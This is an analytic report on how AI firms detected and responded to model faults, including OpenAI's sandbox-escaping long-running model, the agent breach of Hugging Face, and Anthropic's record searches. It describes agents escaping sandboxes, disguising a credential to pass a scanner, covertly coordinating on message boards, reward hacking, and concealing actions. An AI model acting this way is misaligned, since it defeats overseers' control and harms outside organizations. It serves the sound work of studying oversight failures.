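During training, OpenAI had scored answers on how well they fitted the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the scoring favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not. This was a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The goblin and gremlin mentions also spread to the other personalities, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training material.

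In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, so employees testing that model saw goblin references again, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool not to mention goblins.

OpenAI's decision in November was defensible. The goblin metaphors were harmless, and investigating every odd phrase would have left little time for other work. But OpenAI judged the problem by its symptom, and a harmless symptom can have a serious cause. An unintended reward could just as easily have encouraged a dangerous habit, as the thumbs-up ratings may have done a year earlier. As a compromise, OpenAI could have counted goblin mentions separately for each personality. This would have taken little work and might have pointed to the cause before GPT-5.5 began training.

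### Trouble found during limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a case in which staff were better prepared. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company at first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff, reasoning that tests never perfectly match the conditions of actual use.

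Staff soon saw behaviour that the existing tests had missed. In one case, they had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the task instructions called for posting to GitHub, a public site. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and posted to GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

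OpenAI paused access to the model. It used the incidents to write new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows sequences of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

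In the companies' own reviews, this is the clearest example of staff becoming more alert because they expected failure. OpenAI had acted on that expectation before anything went wrong by restricting access, arranging monitoring and keeping the ability to pause the model. Stopping the model was also less disruptive than withdrawing a product from millions of customers, though it deprived OpenAI's researchers of a valuable tool.

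The restrictions did not contain everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

There may also have been earlier warnings. OpenAI reports that previous models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on posting to GitHub. Those were near misses if the models had been looking for a way out. But elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes previous models as stopping when they reached a restriction, so it is unclear how hard they had tried.

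In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its candour and for pausing, but thought the company seemed too little alarmed in its report. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote, arguing that people now expect models to misbehave and respond only when it gets in the way of a planned use. He objected that OpenAI had mostly improved at catching the attempts and had done less to reduce the model's tendency to make them. He also noted that the report does not explain why the old safeguards caught the problem only afterwards.

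OpenAI did train the model to behave better, so his criticism is partly about degree. But he identifies a risk that a successful pause doesn't remove, which is that a team can respond promptly to every incident and still come to regard escape attempts as routine. OpenAI is also adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less, which could be sensible because staff who face too many false alarms stop paying attention. Without published counts, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether the monitor is becoming more accurate or just raising fewer alarms. The day after the report, OpenAI disclosed the more serious Hugging Face breach.

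### How long correction took

| Fault | Who noticed first | Why it did not stand out | Time from release to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Expert testers, before launch | Tests and user ratings looked good | 5 days |
| Claude routing error | Users | Few requests affected at first, and contradictory complaints | 30 days to the first fix, 44 to finish |
| Claude Code memory bug | Users | Staff could not reproduce it | 15 days |
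| Codex settings fault | An outside developer found the cause | No error message, only a sense of slowness | 100 days |
| Goblins | Users and a safety researcher | It seemed harmless | About four months, and longer in GPT-5.5 |
| Long-running model | Staff monitoring its use | Existing tests did not cover it | Not published |

OpenAI corrected the flattery quickly partly because it acted before it fully understood the problem. It saw by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Similarly, Anthropic responded to the compiler fault by undoing the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it could not reproduce the problem there.

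Reversing a change works well when one release reaches everyone at once and the trouble starts the same week. It is much harder when several changes overlap and each affects a few people, because nobody knows which one to undo. Anthropic now plans to introduce risky changes to Claude Code gradually and monitor them before expanding each release. This limits the harm, but a new fault will at first reach only a few people, whose complaints will be easy to miss among everyone else's. The plan therefore depends on comparing the people who have the change with those who don't.

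Anthropic's two reviews also offer a rare chance to see whether promised changes worked. In September 2025 the company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were describing, so the improvement was at best incomplete. But the new faults were in Claude Code's own software, and Anthropic immediately ruled out the systems that run the models. The earlier work had been on those systems and may have helped there.

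The programmer Mike Hearn had criticized the 2025 review for relying on broad quality tests and apparently neglecting unit tests, which check small pieces of code. But the memory bug also passed unit tests, so those would not have been enough. Anthropic's decision to have more employees use exactly the same version as customers addresses the cause more directly.

According to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command during its investigation so that each complaint could be tied to the hardware that had handled the request. Anthropic could have used the same change in August 2025. With such a record, a 0.8% routing error could show up as a cluster of complaints from a few servers.

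### How far to trust the reviews

In all these cases except the long-running model, people outside the company helped reveal the fault. Much of this pattern may come from what companies choose to publish, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that they overlook their own faults. A company that finds a fault before release has no need to explain it publicly. Anthropic noted in its 2025 postmortem, which Willison (2025) quotes, that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail". OpenAI published its goblin account only after Wired had revealed the instruction forbidding goblins, as Roth reported in The Verge.

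A story about a model clever enough to escape its sandbox can also advertise the model. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI kept the July report off its official social-media account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion.

Companies also change their accounts as they learn more or come under pressure. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic's status page listed two bugs, and the postmortem eight days later described three. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. Neither company could have written its full review on the first day, but the finished reviews present a tidy sequence of causes that staff did not have at the time.

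"Normal variation" deserves particular caution because it is also a convenient explanation for a company that responded late. Anthropic could support it by publishing weekly complaint counts, which neither of its reviews includes. If complaints in early August 2025 were within their usual range, the fault was hard to see, but if they were already well above it, staff had a signal and did not act on it.

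Delayed explanations may also reduce the evidence available to everyone. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) observed that Anthropic's explanation came seven weeks after the first change, and that users had meanwhile assumed the problem was their own. People who blame themselves have less reason to report a fault. Others grew angry, and some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. LeadDev recommends telling developers what is happening during an incident, since a detailed review weeks later cannot help them decide whether to trust the tool in the meantime.

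Admissions that make a company look bad are the most credible parts of these reviews. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that it had launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Its statement that the long-running model has not seriously circumvented the new safeguards is less credible, because it favours the company and outsiders cannot check it. Outsiders can check some other claims against independent records. Anyone could see the model's post on GitHub, and Fitch's report showed that OpenAI's Codex investigation had missed something.

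A company's own review is usually the only source on decisions made inside the company. Users could tell in April 2025 that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, but they could not have known that some of OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy before the update launched.

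## How warnings were handled before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates those warnings and describes some of how people responded. This is one of the few published cases where outsiders can see how staff decided whether a model's odd behaviour needed action.

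OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a closed environment with some of its usual safeguards off, to measure everything the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### What staff saw

The first known warning came during training, before the July tests. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service this way, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's report leaves out how the team interpreted this, whom it told, and whether it asked anyone to act.

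Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for flaws as early as May. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July breach. Even so, anyone who had followed up on the late May sighting might have discovered agents misusing accounts on another company's site.

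On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The responders seem not to have noticed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

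The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. When responders looked into the outage the next day, they found an unauthorized user account and other signs of the takeover. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

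Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert went off inside OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same event.

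The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says of the first warning that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but it is much less clear whether the people who could have stopped the training also knew. Most of the disagreement about this case is over that question.

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. OpenAI also admitted in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the breach. The blog post's account is more credible because it is less flattering to the company.

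### Where each warning stopped

The warnings failed at different points in the five steps from anomaly to correction.

| Warning | Who or what saw it | Classification | Escalated to | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Not published | Not published | Not published | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then responders | Activity from a known test | On-call staff | Let the test run | Nothing reported |
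| 5 July | Monitoring and responders, after an outage | Security incident | Leaders of incident response | Repair the service and resume testing | Known weaknesses closed, credentials cancelled |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool, then responders | Unexpected model behaviour | Teams across the company, and executives | Stop the tests | Tests blocked, research model shut down |

The sighting in late May was probably the most valuable warning because OpenAI was still training new research models. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools and channels they were not supposed to use. Each week without a correction may therefore have strengthened the habit, and stopping one test in late June would not have undone it.

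The responders on 27 June investigated the alert well, finding its source and understanding roughly what the agents were doing. The decision to let the test continue is harder to assess because OpenAI gives no reason for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the decision without explaining it. The staff may have thought that the activity was harmless, that stopping the test was somebody else's decision, or that the test environment would contain the agents.

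The warning of 5 July got through all five steps, yet the breach began six days later. The leaders of the response treated the problem as a break-in through faulty software, and they responded quickly by that standard. But they did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service cleared the messages from it, but only as a side effect. OpenAI had kept the old service's storage, so responders could presumably still have read the messages there.

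OpenAI had therefore fixed the flaw it found in the software but left the agents' behaviour as it was. An engineer at the pharmacy chain could make the same mistake by deleting the syrup's leaflet without asking why the chatbot chose it. The chatbot might then pick another wrong leaflet, as the agents found another way out the day after testing resumed.

### Whether staff expected this behaviour

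One possible explanation is that staff had seen so much cheating by models that these cases looked ordinary. OpenAI's report describes reward hacking as "a common problem in training and evaluations" and finds it in all of today's leading models. Most of the cheating OpenAI sees involves looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. The report also notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to separate shortcuts from cheating during training.

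A responder on 27 June could easily have reasoned that a test of hacking skills had produced signs of hacking, as expected. That would explain where the activity came from but not show that it was staying inside the test. What Vaughan calls routine signals misled NASA engineers in a similar way, because each new case of damage seemed to confirm that they understood the machine.

This is an inference from how OpenAI describes reward hacking in general. OpenAI does not say that anyone dismissed a warning because they expected models to cheat, and some evidence points the other way. The internet access in late May broke an explicit restriction, so it was more than a shortcut that might have been allowed. On 5 July responders treated the takeover as serious as soon as they found it. Neither fact rules out the explanation for 27 June, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's staff had come to regard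 all misbehaviour as normal.

OpenAI staff may also have underestimated the models' abilities. Kai Chen, who leads research on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that these abilities had grown faster than the company expected. Staff could have correctly predicted that agents would cheat and still have badly underestimated how far they could go.

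OpenAI's later analysis gives some support to that combination. Staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and counted unauthorized messages between agents. The overall rate had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The steady total masked a worsening fault, as on the dashboard in the earlier calculation. OpenAI made this count after the breach, using detection methods improved with hindsight, so it doesn't show that anyone was watching either figure in May.

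Staff were also tolerating a different fault, one in the tests themselves. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. A little arithmetic shows how lopsided that is:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI attributes broken training tasks partly to the scale of its training, which makes it difficult to check that an agent can solve every task as intended. Tolerating some broken tasks is reasonable if an impossible task only wastes computing time. But broken tasks had become more dangerous, though no more common, because these models rarely gave up and were more likely to turn to methods outside the rules the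 longer they worked on a hard task.

Even a responder who expected nothing in particular would have had to weigh the work lost by stopping a test against the risk of letting it run. In an invented example, suppose the responder put the chance of a serious breach at 2%, and stopping the test would prevent it. If stopping would set OpenAI back one day and a breach would set it back 30, stopping would be worthwhile only if the chance of a breach was above 1 in 30, or 3.3%, so the responder would let the test continue. If the breach would also set other companies back the equivalent of 70 days, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the responder should stop the test. A person on call, like the pharmacy chain's support worker, may give too little weight to harm that strangers suffer.

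### Release pressure and the employees' emails

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the breach. The article, reprinted by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

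The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees. Their warning, as reported, was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that executives knew about the message board or the internet access.

Before the breach, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has studied this breach and knows what to look for. Staff had also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and did not stop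 the test.

Release pressure explains some decisions better than others. It fits the executives' reply to the emails and could explain why testing resumed two days after OpenAI opened a security incident. But OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. Release pressure could still have affected that model's tests indirectly, for instance if the same staff were hurrying to finish a commercial model.

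Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, blamed a "greedy company" in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and called for its management to go. His explanation is close to the "amoral calculator" model that Vaughan rejected as an account of *Challenger*. Some of OpenAI's managers may have been as sincere about the tests as NASA's were about the shuttle, but ignorance is a weaker excuse for the executives who received the emails, because someone had told them in writing what was missing.

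OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese-language summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that it needed to improve faster. His statement about internal channels is compatible with the employees' account, since they did reach the executives but say that nothing happened afterward.

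### Knowledge divided between teams

OpenAI's own documents most directly support a more ordinary explanation, which is that information didn't reach the people who needed it. One team saw the message board in late May and other staff identified it on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response still did not know it existed. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organization is set up can keep information from people without anyone hiding it.

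Each group had information that would have changed how the others understood theirs. On its own, a note asking for a missing file was a curiosity, network scanning during a hacking test could have been just an enthusiastic agent, and a compromised internal service was a familiar kind of security problem. Someone who had seen all three on 5 July would have seen that agents had been communicating against OpenAI's intentions for eight weeks, and that they had also reached the internet and taken control of the service they used to do it.

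OpenAI suggests that nobody connected the warnings because unexpected behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident. A security engineer would look for the flaw in the software, while an alignment researcher would ask why the model had gone looking for one. On 5 July the leaders responded to the flaw, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone raised the alignment question before testing resumed.

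An OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May probably had somewhere to report it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers some internal uses of its models where a model might get around human oversight. The company also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which employees, users and automated monitors could all flag incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI's proposed fixes suggest that the plan did not make clear enough which model behaviour required a report, or who then had to respond.

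### Weak security

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed. Chen partly agreed, citing as causes both OpenAI's insufficient security controls and the unexpectedly fast growth in what models can do. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked why OpenAI, if it had signs that agents were attacking an internal service, was not watching the tests long before they led to the breach.

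Before the breach, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about predictions of superintelligent AI, had argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI systems with methods that other fields already use, such as giving a program access only to what it needs. They also hold that the companies developing and deploying AI have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Applied to this case, their argument would direct attention to OpenAI's engineering and management rather than to the idea of a model too clever for anyone to contain.

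OpenAI's report partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It concludes that long-established security principles, including limited access and strong separation between systems, are as vital as ever. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI now warns against relying fully on any single safeguard. A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that security engineers have always had to plan for unknown flaws, which is why they use several layers of protection.

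Organizations can treat AI as a normal technology without accepting its faults as normal. Airlines regard aircraft as normal technology and still ground them when engineers find a crack. If anything, the comparison makes the decision of 27 June look worse, because a security team that found a human intruder using the same service to move around its network would probably stop the intruder.

Weak security explains why the breach was possible better than it explains why three warnings failed to prevent it. With stronger barriers, the staff could have made the same decisions in May and June without anyone outside OpenAI being harmed. Those decisions would have been just as mistaken, but nobody would have investigated them.

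### Records that could settle the question

The explanations overlap, and all of them may be partly right. They do make different predictions about what OpenAI's internal records contain, though.

| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff expected models to cheat | A note from 27 June calling the activity normal for this test, and many similar alerts that staff had closed | A note recording alarm, or surprise at behaviour nobody had seen before |
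| Release pressure | A deadline or launch date in the discussion about stopping or restarting tests | A decision to restart based on completed safety checks, with no mention of the schedule |
| Divided knowledge | No link between the May observation, the June alert and the July incident | Messages showing that the July leaders had received the earlier reports |
| Unclear escalation rules | Staff asking who could stop the test, or which team should handle it | A correctly filed report that someone with authority rejected |
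| Weak security | Earlier requests for better separation or monitoring that nobody carried out | Evidence that the barriers met a demanding standard and failed only against unknown flaws |

The most useful record would be the on-call log for 27 June, because the responders had enough information that day to ask for the test to stop. OpenAI could also publish how many alerts it had traced to tests in the preceding months and how many times staff had stopped a test. Familiarity would be a plausible explanation if responders had closed 200 such alerts without stopping any tests, but a poor one if this was only the second alert of its kind.

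Records don't show everything people were thinking, and an engineer may write "expected behaviour" because it is the quickest way to close a report. OpenAI could get better evidence by showing the June alert to on-call engineers who don't know the case and telling a randomly chosen half that it comes from a hacking test. If that half recommended stopping the activity much less often than the others, what they were told would be the likely reason. The details of the alert would need to change, because the breach is now so famous that the engineers might recognize it.

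Outsiders currently depend on OpenAI for nearly all information about what the people involved did and decided. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently, but their task was to examine how the models behaved. Outside lawyers also played a large part in OpenAI's response to the breach. There were good reasons to involve them, but a company that has broken into another's systems may be careful about what it publishes on individual decisions.

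In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the "process and operating practices that shaped detection and response activities" before the breach. A full account from that review would have to include the reason for the June decision and what happened to the team's observation in May.

### What OpenAI changed

Alongside new barriers around its research systems, OpenAI announced changes to its incident plan that address most of the five steps. It is writing a severity scale for model misbehaviour, with a required response at each level. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, so the message board should now qualify for escalation even if it has caused no harm. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

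These decision rights matter most for 5 July. An alignment researcher with a say in the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing on the service and whether anything would stop them from doing it again. But the researcher would have needed to know about the earlier warnings, so naming the teams that must attend helps only if someone also searches old alerts and brings them to the meeting.

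OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the tests that previously lacked it, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The pause rule reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when they had to show that flying was dangerous. If the 12:03 alert on 19 July had counted as severe, the rule's 30-minute limit would have required a pause by about 12:33. Staff began stopping the tests about five hours later, at 17:37, and in the meantime the agents had gained further control over OpenAI's own systems.

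The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, however, because that alert was not a false positive. The tool had detected real activity, and the responders had correctly traced it. If "false positive" comes to include any alert with a known source, staff could follow the new rule and still let the test run. OpenAI would need to define the term more narrowly, so that responders must show where the activity comes from and that it is permitted and contained.

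The number of alerts will matter too. If the monitors paged staff 20 times a day and a tenth of the pages took more than half an hour to resolve, the rule would stop two activities daily. Researchers waiting for results would soon press the responders to decide faster, and calling an alert false is the fastest way to avoid a pause. Publishing the number of pages, pauses and false-alert rulings would help outsiders see whether staff were dismissing alerts to avoid pauses.

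In September OpenAI gave employees another way to report suspected misbehaviour by a model. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published with reports on six other incidents, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin report that staff who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

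The appeal would give employees like the two in the New York Times article a formal way to press for disclosure, but it does not directly give them the power to stop a test. It also goes no further than senior leaders. Those two employees had already emailed top executives, and an appeal to the same people might have brought the same answer. An independent reviewer, or a rule that leaders must record their reasons for refusing, would make a refusal harder to forget.

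On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. The message board first appeared during this kind of training. The paper's guidelines include investigations of misbehaviour by models. If a developer had to account for every open investigation before continuing a run, an unexplained sighting like the one in May could hold up training until somebody dealt with it.

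By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had put several technical controls in place. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a research job to halt, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

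The fast halt removes a practical obstacle to stopping a test, but on 27 June the staff advised against stopping at all. The automatic stop is a bigger change because it does not depend on anyone deciding that internet access is serious. It would probably have caught the access the team saw in late May, but it would not catch agents that only left messages for one another inside OpenAI's network. To catch those, the company still depends on its other monitors and on employees who think a strange note is worth reporting.

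## What AI companies found when they searched their own records

Alerts and complaints catch only the faults that somebody notices at the time. Old records can reveal others if a company has kept them and someone searches them. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. By mid-September, Meta, Google and OpenAI had confirmed further cases of their models accessing systems they should not have.

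### How the incidents came to light

On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found possible cases that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which belonged to the incidents. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic contacted the three organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose tests were involved. It reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

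In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its July search had missed. It was in a set of runs with internet access that nobody had checked, which staff came across while gathering transcripts for METR, the research organization that also examined OpenAI's models after the breach. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

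The Information made Meta's case public on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026), the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Ortutay reported in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) that Meta confirmed the breach, blamed a wrong setting in a test that Irregular ran, and promised a report after its investigation.

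Google had three incidents in May, also in a test run by Irregular. It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026), so Google had probably known for about seven weeks. Google's security team had contacted the affected organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google had not told the public because it did not consider the events an example of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions.

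At the end of July, CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had found other escapes from containment while reviewing the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI described incidents in tests by outside partners, including one at Irregular. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers, which they had used as a message board. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August by searching the open web. The Next Web dates the activity to May and adds, citing Reuters, that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

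| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | What led to the discovery | Records examined | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 runs | Irregular and the organizations it could reach, from 27 July; the public on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Preparing transcripts for METR | About 481 million transcripts, after the discovery | Affected parties, then the public |
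| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | The public in August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Probably late July | Probably Irregular's notice | Not given | Affected organizations; the public on 18 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September | Not given; outsiders found it separately | Not given | The public on 4 September, through the press |

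Only Anthropic has published enough to show how its search worked. The four companies' cases are also not fully independent, because Irregular confirmed that the same security problems were behind the Gemini incidents and those at other companies. Anthropic's search probably helped the others, because once Irregular knew about the open internet connection, it could check every customer's tests for it.

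### What a search can measure

Dated records show how long an incident went undiscovered. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest April case and about seven to find the one from January. These delays are more informative than how quickly a team responds after discovery. The UK government's AI Security Institute contained its own incident within roughly an hour of finding it in August, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for the test.

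The events with published dates had happened between January and July, so much of the rise in reported cases in August and September was a rise in detection. The news coverage could make it sound like a sudden outbreak. By early August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* was counting the third such case in recent weeks.

A search also gives a minimum for how many events staff missed. At Anthropic, that minimum was three in July and four by the end of August. The July search covered the 141,006 runs that staff, using an AI agent to look, believed could have reached the internet, but the January case was not among them. The number of records searched can therefore sound reassuring even when the search leaves out relevant ones.

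The second search was about 3,400 times larger, and it found all four known incidents again. This was a useful check on the search, but a small one, since a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the four looked like, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar case.

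The wide search may also have missed incidents because Claude did the second-stage reading, and an AI reader can share a blind spot with the AI it is checking. This happened when Anthropic replayed the incidents to a newer set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying because they accepted the model's written belief that it was in a simulation. The wide search did find that incident.

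Some events leave no record to search. The pharmacy chain could compare every dose its chatbot had stated since Monday with the right leaflet and count the wrong ones in an afternoon, but the log would not show which parents had given the dose. If the father had not typed that he was holding the concentrated drops, the chatbot's reply would look like a correct answer about syrup.

### Why nobody had noticed

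Transcripts show what a model did but little about what staff were thinking, so outsiders have only the companies' explanations for that. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were online. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could have different expectations of how the tests would run.

If that is right, most of these anomalies got no further than the first of the five steps because nobody saw them, so nobody needed to dismiss an alert as normal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had largely left out tests run by outside firms. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been a random tenth, it would have had a 10% chance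 of including an incident confined to one run, and a 34% chance of including at least one run from the incident that involved four.

Anthropic also observed that a test with only fictional targets can appear low-risk, which suggests that staff expected such tests to be safe. They knew that models misbehave, but this had not led them to expect failures in the test environment, and they had relied largely on one barrier, the environment's configuration.

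The same post describes a failure that does resemble a support worker closing a ticket. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks and a person had to review each flag, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for problems ranging from being broken to letting a model cheat.

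Reviewers may have wrongly dismissed flags out of habit or because the queue was long. Anthropic does not say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or why. It could learn much more about the cause by having new reviewers judge a few hundred old flags without seeing the first verdicts, then checking whether the original errors became more common as the queue grew or as a reviewer saw more flags of the same kind. Of the records mentioned in these disclosures, the old verdicts would be the most direct evidence of whether familiarity makes staff miss things.

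### Counting incidents from outside

METR had already been collecting cases for a report on risks at several companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25, the agent both went beyond its task and took some step to conceal what it had done. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

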